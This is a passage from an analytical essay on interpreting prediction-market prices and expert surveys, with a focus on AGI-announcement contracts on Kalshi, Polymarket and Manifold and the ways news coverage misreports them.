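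No comparable record exists for contracts that will resolve decades from now. Kalshi's data begin in 2021 and the Polymarket data in these studies begin in late 2022 or 2023, so none of the datasets can cover even five years of a contract's trading. Checking whether a price of 5 cents corresponds to a 5% or a 3% chance on such long-term questions would take hundreds of unrelated questions, but many questions about the distant future depend on the same few developments in technology or politics.

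Measuring calibration from the first few years of results would be misleading. Suppose 100 contracts on separate events "by 2050" trade at 10 cents, and four of the events happen by 2035. Those four contracts pay, but the other 96 can't resolve NO until 2050. A study in 2035 would find that every resolved contract priced at 10 cents had paid.

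## What other evidence shows the spread?

If a price alone doesn't show how much traders disagree, a second number might. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried pairing a price with poll results for the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents on Tradesports. Polls suggested that about 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win than John Kerry.

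### A price plus a poll

Wolfers and Zitzewitz took "more likely to win" to mean a belief above 50%, and assumed that traders' beliefs were distributed like the public's. If those beliefs form a bell curve, the only unknowns are its mean and standard deviation, and the price and the poll give two equations for finding them.

Under log utility the price equals the mean belief, so the mean is 55%. In a normal distribution, 62% of people are above the point 0.306 standard deviations below the mean. Here 62% of people hold beliefs above 50%, which is 5 points below the mean, so the standard deviation of beliefs is 5/0.306, or about 16 points.

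If traders stake everything, as in Manski's market, 55% of them must have beliefs above 55%. According to the poll, 62% have beliefs above 50%, so only 7% have beliefs between 50% and 55%. A bell curve must be very wide to have so few people in that range, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

| Traders' attitude to risk | Implied mean belief | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | 58% | 28 points |
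| Relative risk aversion 1/3 | 56% | 20 points |
| Log utility | 55% | 16 points |
| Relative risk aversion 3 | 55% | 15 points |
| Relative risk aversion 20 | 54% | 14 points |

The mean hardly changes, but the estimated spread of beliefs doubles from the bottom of the table to the top. The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If traders stake everything and their beliefs are spread evenly over a range, that range runs from 23% to 94%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 28 for a bell curve.

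We can infer very little about the spread from the price and the poll without assuming a shape for the distribution of beliefs. Suppose traders have log utility and equal wealth. If 62% of them believe Bush has a 60% chance of winning and the rest believe he has a 47% chance, the price is 55 cents. The price is also 55 cents if 62% believe he has an 85% chance and the rest believe he has a 6% chance. The two groups' beliefs are 13 points apart in the first case and 79 in the second, but both cases match the price and the poll.

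The estimate also depends on which poll is used. The polls ranged from 60% to 64%, and under log utility that difference alone changes the standard deviation from 20 points to 14. Most poll respondents had probably never traded the contract.

### Positions, orders and volume

Exchanges have better data on the traders themselves. Under log utility, the number of contracts people hold reveals how far their beliefs are from the price, provided we know how much money they have. If everyone is equally wealthy, adding up their purchases gives:

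average distance of beliefs from the price = 2p(1 − p) × (pairs of contracts held) / (traders' total wealth)

Suppose traders hold 1,000 pairs of YES and NO contracts at a price of 50 cents. Their beliefs are 10 points from the price on average if they have $5,000 between them, but only 1 point if they have $50,000. An exchange can count the pairs, but it can't see how much money its users have elsewhere or how much of it they would bet.

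Orders waiting in the book are weaker evidence. An offer to buy YES at 71 cents suggests that the buyer thinks the probability is above 71%, unless the buyer wants insurance or plans to resell. But someone who thinks the probability is 70% might leave an offer at 20 cents in case another trader panics. And people whose beliefs are far from the price have often already accepted someone else's offer, so their beliefs may be missing from the book.

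Trading volume is even harder to interpret, because disagreement is only one reason for it. Traders split between beliefs of 2% and 98% could buy all their contracts on the first day and hold them until the event resolves, leaving months without trading even though they disagreed as much as ever. This may happen for shorter periods on Kalshi, where Angelini found many hours with no trading in inflation contracts despite substantial open positions.

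News can also cause trading, but only if traders react to it differently. Suppose all traders have constant absolute risk aversion, and a report multiplies each trader's odds by four. A price of 50 cents rises to 80 cents, but nobody wants to change their position. Trading after news can even be a sign that traders are coming to agree. When traders in the earlier crowd, with beliefs of 20% and 80%, moved halfway to the price, they disagreed less and wanted to hold 60 contracts each instead of 120. Each would have to trade 60 contracts to get there.

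Trading volume can be enormous even when traders' beliefs don't differ at all, because some people enjoy betting. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a market in which everybody has the same belief and trades for "action". These traders want cheap entertainment, so they bet with each other at a price equal to their shared belief. If most of them want to back one team, such as the Boston Red Sox, the price stays at that level only if enough other people will take the opposite side for fun or profit.

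A volatile price is only weak evidence of disagreement. Suppose a price is always a good forecast, so that nobody can predict the direction of its next move. If it starts at p, the expected sum of its squared changes up to resolution is p(1 − p), whether or not traders agree. For example, if all traders agree that a coin toss is even, the price starts at 50 cents and makes a single move of 50 cents when the coin lands, and 0.5² is 0.25. If news arrives gradually, the price makes many smaller moves, but their squares still add up to 0.25 on average. More movement than this, across many markets, would suggest that prices overreact or that small orders move them too much, neither of which requires a wide spread of beliefs.

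### Contracts at several thresholds

Kalshi lists separate contracts on whether monthly inflation will be above 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and so on. Suppose these three cost 70, 40 and 15 cents. Subtracting neighbouring prices gives a 30% chance of inflation up to 0.2%, 30% for 0.2% to 0.3%, 25% for 0.3% to 0.4%, and 15% for anything higher. Angelini built distributions like this for 85 inflation releases. The typical distribution had a mean of about 0.25% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

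As with the Polymarket inflation curve, this standard deviation measures the spread of possible inflation figures, not disagreement among traders. Traders would produce the prices in the example if they all believed in its curve. Under log utility with equal wealth, they would also produce them if 30% were almost certain of a figure up to 0.2%, another 30% were almost certain of 0.2 to 0.3%, and so on. The traders would then disagree as much as those prices allow.

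A standard result in statistics explains why the prices can't separate these cases. When we average several people's curves:

variance of the combined curve = average variance of each person's curve + variance of people's means

The first term on the right is individual uncertainty, and the second is disagreement about the likely figure. Threshold prices reveal at most their total, which sets an upper limit on disagreement. If prices equal average beliefs and the combined standard deviation is 0.1 points, the standard deviation of each trader's mean forecast across the group could be anywhere from zero to 0.1 points.

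Angelini measured disagreement separately, using the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts in a Reuters poll of professionals. The curves from Kalshi prices tended to be wider when that gap was wider. But a month that is hard to forecast may make people both less certain and more divided, so the two widths could rise together without measuring the same thing. The Reuters gap also depends only on the two most extreme forecasters, who may never have traded on Kalshi.

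Angelini describes the curves as a mixture of information, beliefs, attitudes to risk and trading conditions. They can still be useful forecasts. In 30 cases, the mean from Kalshi prices was within 0.05 points of the professionals' median, but the prices gave a relatively high chance of inflation above 0.4%. Inflation exceeded 0.4% in half of those cases. The curves showed a risk of high inflation that their means did not, but this is evidence about the accuracy of the prices rather than about disagreement among traders.

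### Asking people directly

Manski suggested the simpler method of asking people for their probabilities. A survey can cover a random sample of any group, instead of only those who choose to trade, and each answer is one person's belief. By 2004 economists had asked people how likely they were to lose their jobs or live to a certain age. The main drawback, as Manski acknowledged, was that these surveys didn't pay people for accuracy.

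A proper scoring rule can fix this by making honesty the best strategy on average. Suppose a respondent reports a probability r and pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. If their actual belief is q, they expect a penalty of:

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The respondent can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when r equals q. Respondents therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting their actual belief.

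The same formula shows why the incentive can be weak. If the maximum penalty is $100, someone who believes 70% but reports 80% expects to lose only $1 by exaggerating. Rounding 67% to 70% has an expected cost of 9 cents. In the Probability Football contest, which used a rule of this kind, players' answers still bunched at 0%, 100% and certain numbers in between, even after Wolfers and Zitzewitz removed the players who most often gave extreme answers. Clusters in a histogram of survey answers may therefore come from rounding instead of separate schools of thought.

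Scoring rules also can't be applied until the outcome is known, which is a problem for questions about the distant future. Paying people to take part doesn't make them representative. Those who agree to spend an hour answering questions about AI may have different views from those who refuse, and neither group necessarily resembles the traders in a particular market.

### What AI experts disagree about

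The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with a panel of 339 experts. One question was whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had been solved at the time. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. A market price of 60 cents would not have shown this disagreement.

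For questions about quantities, panelists gave a median and a range, so Murphy and colleagues could separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people, which threshold prices combine. Across these questions, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in forecasts and disagreement for 51%. The disagreement was very large on some questions. For example, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

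A later round, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert forecast it for 2050 and the median superforecaster for 2047.

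The summary also gives experts' probability of AGI as 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, on the same assumption. Those years show how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree. They would be the same if every expert had given exactly those dates, and could be the same if many experts were confident of the 2030s and many others expected nothing before 2080. The summary doesn't report how far apart individual experts' median years were.

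It does show disagreement on other questions. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be comparable to that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity rose from 38% to 53%. The other 47% in 2026 thought a larger or smaller impact more likely. 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Like the Bush poll, these figures show how many people are on each side of a threshold, but not how far they are from it.

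AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of individual responses. It notes that earlier summary charts of a large survey of AI researchers showed only a random selection of individual responses.

Wording can distort the spread too. One of the panel's early questions asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the report originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the expected share of panelists is not the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the text.

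Suppose panelists expect 90% of their colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer about 36%. Two people certain of opposite outcomes should answer 90% and 20%, so the survey would put them 70 points apart when their beliefs are 100 points apart. The institute has a good reason to ask this way, since it can check in 2030 what the panelists say. But, as titotal suggests, it could also have asked each person directly for the chance of rapid progress.

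### What Metaculus shows

Metaculus publishes more about its forecasters' disagreement than an exchange can. On a yes/no question, its charts show the median forecast and the range covering the middle half of forecasts. If that range runs from 10% to 60%, a quarter of the forecasts are below 10% and a quarter are above 60%, with recent forecasts counting for more.

On a question about dates, Metaculus combines forecasters' curves into a single curve. A range on that curve mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people, just as threshold prices do. (The date ladders on AGI, which list contracts with successively later deadlines, have the same problem.)

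Forecasters on Metaculus earn points for accuracy, for doing better than the community and for forecasting early, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. These rewards encourage them to take questions seriously. But they choose which questions to answer, and they can usually see the community's forecast before updating their own. Their published forecasts may therefore be closer together than independent opinions would be.

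### What to combine with a price

The best evidence to add to a price would be a survey of the people who trade at it. Each trader would privately state a probability for the exact event in the contract, once before seeing the price and again after, since the two answers can differ.

Matching those answers to each trader's position would also show whose beliefs affect the price most. A large order can reflect either a strong belief or a large budget, and the trader's stated belief would help distinguish the two. Matching answers to positions for all traders would show whether the price is close to the simple average of their beliefs or depends on a few large accounts.

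Traders might lie in a survey if their answers could move the price. Someone who owns thousands of YES contracts can gain more by persuading others that the event is likely than by answering honestly for the few dollars a scoring rule pays. The researchers would therefore have to keep the answers secret until the market closes, which makes the survey less useful for interpreting the price before then.

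When nobody can survey the traders, the best substitute is a survey of well-informed people, taken on the same date about the same event, with every individual answer published. Suppose a contract trades at 30 cents. If most of the people surveyed say between 25 and 35%, the price is probably close to a widely held view. If half say 5% and half say 55%, there are two camps whose reasons are worth comparing, even if the reader doesn't know which camp has more money in the market.

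## What do AI timeline markets price, and how are they misreported?

The best-known contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI) pay out if a company announces that it has built AGI, whether or not it has. They are easier to settle because an announcement is public and nobody has to agree on what AGI is. But their price depends partly on whether traders expect a company to call its system AGI.

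### What has to happen for a contract to pay

Kalshi displays its main contracts under the question "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", but they pay on an announcement by OpenAI. According to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of these contracts by the crypto wallet Solflare, they pay "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and Kalshi takes the answer from OpenAI. Kalshi registered the product under a more accurate name, listed in the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?"

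Polymarket has a contract on nearly the same event. It pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces that it has created AGI, according to Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* Official information from OpenAI is the main source, but credible news reports also count. ClearMarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which compares exchanges' rules, notes that the rules include no way to decide between these sources if they conflict. Polymarket settles the contract through UMA, a system in which an approved user proposes an answer that stands unless someone challenges it.

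Neither rule defines AGI. YES would pay if OpenAI announced AGI based on a system that outside experts found unimpressive, and NO would pay if OpenAI built a system that could do every job better than people but never called it AGI.

Kalshi has another set of contracts that pay if any company announces AGI, while Manifold lets people bet on AGI's arrival. The Manifold market *Will we get AGI before 2029?* describes AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and resolves YES if someone has "created and publicly announced" one by the deadline.

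| Contract | What must happen | Price and date |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI before 2030 | OpenAI announces AGI | 45 cents, 17 June 2026 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | OpenAI or its representative announces AGI | 13 cents, 17 June 2026 |
| Kalshi, any company before 2029 | Some company announces AGI | 62 cents, April 2026 |
| Manifold, AGI before 2029 | Someone creates AGI and announces it | 29%, 18 April 2026 |

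The last two rows have the same deadline, but the price for an announcement of AGI is more than twice the price for AGI itself. If the same traders had set both prices, and the prices were probabilities, they would imply about a 33% chance that a company announces AGI before 2029 and Manifold's judges don't accept it. That figure is very rough because the two markets have different traders, and one group bets play money. Still, anyone who reports the 62 cents as the chance of AGI is ignoring a distinction that could account for 33 percentage points.

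Manifold's rule is closer to what most readers want to know, but someone has to judge whether a system qualifies. The person who opened the "before 2029" question and its sister questions later deleted their account. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, users then discussed tying the whole set to a demanding version of the Turing test, in which an AI must pass for human in conversation. In November 2025 a moderator instead tied the "before 2029" question to another Manifold question, about the specific year in which AGI arrives. This gave people who had already bet a somewhat different contract, so a price change around that date could reflect the new rule rather than a change in traders' beliefs about AI.

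Other Manifold questions use different resolution criteria. One explicitly does not accept a company's own claim without outside verification. *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* leaves the definition of AGI to future voters.

If it is unclear at the deadline whether AGI exists, Manifold will cancel the question that requires outside verification and refund everybody. Suppose a trader gives a clear YES a 20% chance, a clear NO 50%, and an unclear result 30%. Since an unclear result means a refund for both sides, the trader should ignore it and value YES at 20/70, or about 29%. If everyone held that view, the price would be about 29%, even though they all gave a clear YES only a 20% chance.

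### Kalshi's ladder on 17 June 2026

Kalshi's OpenAI contracts have successive deadlines. On 17 June 2026, YES cost 5 cents for an announcement before 2027, 29 cents for one before 2028, and 45 cents for one before 2030. If we treat these prices as probabilities, the difference between consecutive prices is the probability of an announcement between those two deadlines.

| When OpenAI announces AGI | Calculation | Implied chance |
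|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | 5 | 5% |
| 2027 | 29 − 5 | 24% |
| 2028 or 2029 | 45 − 29 | 16% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 100 − 45 | 55% |

The implied chance of an announcement in 2027 stands out. If there is none in 2026, the chance of one in 2027 is 24/95, or about 25%. If there is none by the end of 2027, the chance of one in the next two years is 16/71, or about 23%, which is only about 12% a year.

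Traders may have had a reason to single out 2027, but small errors in the prices could also explain part of the pattern. Octagon AI, a market research service, recorded the ladder a few months earlier, in about late February or March. YES then cost 28 cents for "before 2028" and 48 cents for "before 2030", while NO cost 73 and 57 cents. Subtracting the NO prices from $1 gives the prices at which traders could sell YES, 27 and 43 cents. The implied chance for 2028 and 2029 combined was therefore between 15% (43 − 28) and 21% (48 − 27), depending on which prices one used. The 16% from June probably has a similar margin of error.

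The 55% in the last row is also easy to misread. It covers OpenAI announcing AGI in 2031, announcing it in 2080, or never announcing it because the company goes bankrupt or decides to avoid the term.

As with the inflation contracts, these percentages don't show how much traders disagree. Every trader might believe exactly what the table says, or there might be two equally rich camps with log utility:

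| When OpenAI announces AGI | First camp | Second camp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2027 | 48% | 0% | 24% |
| 2028 or 2029 | 32% | 0% | 16% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 10% | 100% | 55% |

The first camp gives an announcement before 2030 a 90% chance, and the second considers it impossible. The ladder would look the same if everyone gave it a 45% chance.

Disagreement among traders can even make the ladder look as if it reflects a shared theory. In *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of forecasts, Ånestrand thinks that Manifold's prices get the shape of the curve right, with the probability of AGI rising quickly at first and more slowly after 2029, partly because AGI may be harder than expected if it hasn't arrived by then. This argument is sensible, and some traders may accept it, but disagreement alone can produce the same shape. Suppose half of the traders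 expect a 40% chance of AGI in any year that begins without it, and the other half expect 2%. Their average belief implies a 21% chance for the first year but only about 7% for the fifth, if AGI hasn't arrived before then, so the curve slows sharply even though no trader expects progress to slow.

### Two prices for nearly the same announcement

Kalshi's price for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 was 5 cents on 17 June, and Polymarket's was 13 cents. At those prices, someone could buy YES on Kalshi for 5 cents and NO on Polymarket for 87 cents. The pair would cost 92 cents and pay $1 whether or not OpenAI made an announcement, provided both exchanges resolved their contracts the same way.

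The real profit would be smaller, because people can't always trade at the displayed price. Suppose YES on Kalshi actually costs 6 cents and NO on Polymarket costs 89. If both exchanges use Kalshi's fee formula, fees add about 1.1 cents, and the pair costs 96.1 cents. The profit is then 3.9 cents, or about 4% over six and a half months.

The total profit available was small. Polymarket's version had only 504 traders and $78,000 of trading by 11 June 2026, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a page of trading statistics. The market had $9,139 of liquidity, only part of which would have been available near the current price. If a trader could buy 500 pairs at 96.1 cents each, they would tie up $480 to make about $20.

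Interest in the question seems to have declined. Polymarket's contract on an announcement in 2024 drew $907,000 of trading, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* The 2025 contract drew $358,000, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. In June, the 2026 contract still had more than six months to run, but trading would have needed to speed up considerably for it to catch up.

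The two contracts might also resolve differently. A senior OpenAI executive might tell an interviewer that the company has, in effect, already created AGI, and newspapers might report this as an announcement. Polymarket could then resolve YES because a company representative said it, while Kalshi could resolve NO because OpenAI hadn't formally announced anything. The trader who bought YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket would lose both bets. If the chance of this is about 4% and the opposite mismatch is impossible, the expected profit disappears.

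Such a mismatch is plausible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that AGI may have "whooshed by" with little immediate effect on society, Octagon AI reports, and some people would call that an announcement. If traders thought there was an 8% chance of a remark that counted on Polymarket but not on Kalshi, that would explain the whole gap between 5 and 13 cents, and the two groups of traders would agree about everything else. But the rules may have had nothing to do with the gap. Polymarket's price may have stayed too high for months because a trader would earn only $20 by correcting it.

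### When a later deadline costs less

In April 2026, Kalshi displayed 62 cents for any company announcing AGI before 2029 and 58 cents for any company announcing it before 2030. These prices cannot both be the probabilities of those events, because every announcement before 2029 is also an announcement before 2030, so the second contract must be at least as likely to pay out as the first. Reading them as probabilities would imply a −4% chance of a first announcement in 2029.

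If both displayed prices had been available, a trader could have guaranteed a profit by buying NO on "before 2029" for 38 cents and YES on "before 2030" for 58 cents. The pair would have cost 96 cents, and it pays $2 if the first announcement comes in 2029 and $1 otherwise.

But the displayed prices weren't both available, and the bids and asks at the time were consistent with a chance that rises with the deadline. Some invented quotes show how this can happen:

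| Contract | Best bid | Best ask | Last trade | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 52 cents | 62 cents | 62 cents | 57 cents |
| Before 2030 | 58 cents | 68 cents | 58 cents | 63 cents |

Here the last person to trade the earlier contract bought at the ask, and the last person to trade the later one sold at the bid. The midpoints rise from 57 to 63 cents, as they should. The apparent arbitrage also disappears, because NO on "before 2029" costs 48 cents and YES on "before 2030" costs 68, for a total of $1.16. Buying both is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the chance of a first announcement in 2029 is above 16%.

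The displayed prices probably came from two people trading at opposite ends of wide gaps between bid and ask. A reader who saw only those prices might instead conclude that traders were irrational or disagreed wildly.

### Reporting an announcement as AGI

*The Race to Singularity* (Mammoth Times, 9 February 2026) reported that Kalshi traders saw a 42% chance that OpenAI would "achieve AGI" before 2030. Kalshi's rule mentions only an announcement, although the market's title makes this mistake easy. The article also said that resolution often relied on independent audits and a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, as well as on official announcements. This would have led readers to think that somebody independent had to check.

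In late 2025, The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* described similar contracts correctly, saying that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of "announcing" the following year that it had developed AGI. Mammoth Times could have written: "On 9 February 2026, a Kalshi contract that pays $1 if OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 cost 42 cents."

The difference matters most when a company has reasons to speak or stay silent that have little to do with its technology. It might announce AGI to attract investors, or avoid the term because of regulators. Employees may also know about a planned announcement before anyone else. The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop their staff from betting on confidential information. Such bets could make the price a better forecast of the announcement without adding evidence about whether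 the announcement would be true.

### Reporting a price as what people believe

Mammoth Times also wrote that the 42% price suggested that "nearly half of the informed betting public" believed AGI was less than four years away. This misreads the price as the share of traders who hold that belief. If traders have log utility and equal wealth, a 42% price means that their average belief is 42%, but the share who think an announcement is more likely than not could be anything from zero to about 84%. It would be zero if every trader put the probability at 42%, and close to 84% if that many traders put it slightly above 50% and the rest put it at zero.

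The article said that the period before AGI would "likely conclude before the decade is out". This contradicts even its own reading of the price, because a 42% chance of an announcement by then means a 58% chance of none.

In early 2026, Octagon AI's summary of the market stated that traders expected OpenAI to achieve AGI "before 2026". That year had already begun, and the same page recorded that Kalshi's contract on an announcement by the end of 2025 had resolved NO. The summary also contradicted the page's table, which listed a price of 16 cents for an announcement before 2027. A correct summary would be: "YES on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 costs 16 cents, and buyers lose their money unless OpenAI makes that announcement, which the price implies is unlikely."

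Exchanges misreport these prices too. In May 2026, Polymarket's page for a market on an OpenAI announcement described a YES price of 14 cents as "trader consensus" that heavily favoured NO. The price does favour NO, but "consensus" implies that traders agreed. They might have agreed, or 14% of the money might have belonged to people who were certain that OpenAI would make the announcement. Polymarket could instead write, "YES costs about 14 cents, after $68,632 of trading."

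Mammoth Times supported its talk of a "growing consensus" with another misleading number. It said that weekly trading across all major platforms was nearing $6 billion, and that this liquidity made the prices hard to manipulate. But trading in other markets, such as football, doesn't make the price of an AGI contract harder to manipulate. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement had attracted $68,632 in total by May, about one 87,000th of that weekly figure. People do bet heavily on some AI questions. The Information reports nearly $10 million in bets on OpenAI's latest model.

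### Reporting a forecast as a bet

The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* calls Metaculus's questions "prediction markets", and one commenter discusses Metaculus's "traders". AI Impacts points out that Metaculus is not a market.

In this case, the wrong word led to a wrong explanation. The post had found two Metaculus forecasts of when AI systems would arrive that seemed inconsistent with a third. The commenter suggested there might be "unexploited arbitrage opportunities". But nobody can buy one forecast and sell another on Metaculus. A forecaster who notices an inconsistency can submit better numbers and perhaps earn some points, but can't make trades that would both profit from the inconsistency and remove it.

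Reports that cite Manifold need a different correction, because people do bet there, but with play money. The Information mentioned this when it cited Manifold's prices. A report that doesn't mention it should be corrected to say, for example, "On Manifold, where people bet play money, the price of AGI before 2029 was 29% on 18 April 2026."

### Reporting an old price, or a small bet, as a surge

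Mammoth Times said that the price of "before 2030" had "climbed steadily" and was up by 10% in six months. It didn't say whether this meant 10 percentage points, from 32 to 42 cents, or a tenth of the earlier price, from about 38 to 42 cents. It also didn't say when anyone had last traded or what prices people were offering.

Without those details, the market can appear to have moved when it hasn't. A reader who compared the article's 42% with Octagon AI's 48% a few weeks later might have reported a jump of 6 points. But people could sell at only 43 cents when Octagon AI recorded its figures, so the whole jump might have come from comparing a last trade with an asking price. By 3 April, Solflare was displaying 44 cents.

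Small bets can also cause real but unimportant price movements. In Manifold's play-money market *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one user moved the price from 23% to 15% by spending 500 mana, according to the comments. New users get twice that amount free. A headline reporting that the chance of an AGI claim had fallen by a third would have described the price accurately but made a small bet look like important news.

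On Polymarket, the price of an announcement before 2027 was 12 cents in early June 2026 and 13 cents on 17 June. Total trading, to the nearest thousand, was $78,000 both in early June and on 11 June. So hardly anyone traded for at least about a week, and the price mostly reflected standing offers in the order book. A careful report would say, "The price is 13 cents, little changed since early June, and few people are trading."

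Deadlines also make prices harder to interpret, because the chance of an announcement before a fixed date should fall as the date approaches and nothing happens. Kalshi's price for "before 2027" was 15 cents on 3 April 2026. If the daily chance of an announcement had stayed the same, the price should have fallen to about 11 cents by 17 June. It was 5 cents, so something besides the passage of time had probably lowered it. If a contract instead stays at 15 cents for months, its traders are giving each remaining day a higher chance of an announcement.

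### Reporting a 50% date as a consensus

The Information wrote that Manifold's traders "think it's a coin flip" whether AGI will arrive before or after 2036. A price of 50% for "before 2036" doesn't show that any trader thinks this. Half of the money could belong to people who expect AGI in 2028 and the other half to people who expect it in 2070, and none of them would consider 2036 especially likely. The Information could have written that "the price of AGI before 2036 was about 50% on Manifold."

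A Manifold user made a related mistake in the comments on the "before 2029" question. At the time, the 50% date implied by prices was in 2028 for AGI and in 2033 for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The user asked why people thought it would take five years to get from AGI to superintelligence, though perhaps nobody thought that.

The post about Metaculus ran into this problem with two questions on general AI. The community's median date was April 2026 for a "weakly general" system and January 2031 for a stronger one, a difference of about 57 months. When Metaculus asked directly how long the gap would be, the median answer was about 26 months. One commenter correctly pointed out that all three answers could come from the same perfectly consistent people. Three imaginary forecasters show how:

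| Forecaster | Weaker system | Stronger system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2034 | 8 years |
| B | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| C | 2032 | 2035 | 3 years |
| Median | 2028 | 2034 | 3 years |

The medians for the two systems are six years apart, but the median gap is three years. Each median comes from a different person. Forecasters may also have forgotten to update one of the questions, or different people may have answered each one, as other commenters suggested.

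### Comparing different questions

Mammoth Times compared Kalshi's 42% with a Metaculus forecast of AGI by 2030 or 2031, and concluded that "the financial markets are slightly more aggressive". That doesn't follow, because if the chance is 42% before 2030, it reaches 50% some time after that, perhaps in 2030 or 2031.

The two questions also differ too much for the comparison to be useful. The stronger system in Metaculus's question must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it, answer exam questions in many subjects, and solve interview-level programming problems. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. OpenAI could announce AGI without a system that can do the robot task, and an AI could meet every requirement without OpenAI announcing anything.

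A better sentence would report the two figures separately and drop the false ranking: "A Kalshi contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 costs 42 cents; Metaculus's median date for an AI that meets a list of tests, including one in robotics, is 2030 or 2031."

Contracts on the same exchange can also differ in this way. In April 2026, a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 cost 44 cents, and one on any company doing so cost 58 cents. If both prices were probabilities, the 14-point difference would be the chance that some other company announces AGI by then and OpenAI doesn't. It would not mean that one group of traders was more optimistic about AI than the other.

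### Is a rough number better than none?

Defenders of these markets can accept all these criticisms and still argue that a rough public number is better than nothing. Mammoth Times calls prediction markets "perhaps the most honest tool" for judging the future, because people must risk money on what they say. The Information says more cautiously that the bets "may hold clues" to what people who follow AI expect.

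The contracts are easier to check than technology leaders' forecasts, because each contract has a deadline and a written rule, and its price on any given day is on record. Altman has said that AGI could arrive within "a few thousand days", which Mammoth Times described as a perfect match for 2029 or 2030. Three thousand days from the date of that article would be April 2034. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects an AI that can learn as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, according to The Information. It would be hard to show that either forecast was wrong before the mid-2030s.

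On 17 June 2026, Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices for an AGI announcement by OpenAI before 2027 differed by a factor of more than two, but neither was near 60%. Someone who had read online that OpenAI was about to announce AGI could have learned from either price that people with money at stake mostly weren't betting on it.

Showing that the numbers are accurate is harder. Kalshi's contracts for 2024 and 2025 both resolved NO. A forecaster who gave each announcement a 15% chance would have expected two NOs with 72% probability, and one who gave each a 1% chance would have expected them with 98% probability. Two results are hardly enough to distinguish these forecasters, though their forecasts differ by a factor of 15. Polymarket's contracts for the same years add almost no evidence, because they were about the same announcements.

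Whether a rough number helps also depends on its use. An editor deciding whether to keep a reporter free for an OpenAI announcement could reasonably use Kalshi's price. A student deciding whether to start a four-year degree in translation needs to know what AI will be able to do and whether anyone will still pay human translators. Kalshi's price of 45 cents for "before 2030" doesn't measure either. A student who reads it as a 45% chance that the degree will be worthless would be better off without the number, because they might then have looked at how well AI translates now and asked translators about their work.

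## Can a market price the risk of an AI catastrophe?

People who bet that OpenAI will announce AGI can collect and spend their winnings if it does, but nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone. Many possible disasters fall between these two cases. An extra dollar would be worth less to the winner after some of them than it is today, and more after others.

### What a dollar is worth after a disaster

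Let m be the value of an extra dollar to a trader if the event happens, divided by its value if the event doesn't happen. If banks have closed and shops are empty, m might be 0.1. If the trader has lost a job but can still buy food, m might be 2.

Suppose the trader gives the event probability q and buys one YES contract at price p, a stake too small to change m. With probability q, the trader gains 1 − p dollars, each worth m. With probability 1 − q, the trader loses p dollars, each worth 1. The trader is indifferent when:

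qm(1 − p) = (1 − q)p

Solving for p gives:

p = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

When m is 1, this is just q. A trader who believes the event has a 20% chance would be indifferent at these prices:

| Worth of a dollar if the event happens (m) | Price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33 cents |
| 1 | 20 cents |
| 0.1 | 2.4 cents |
| 0, as in extinction | 0 |

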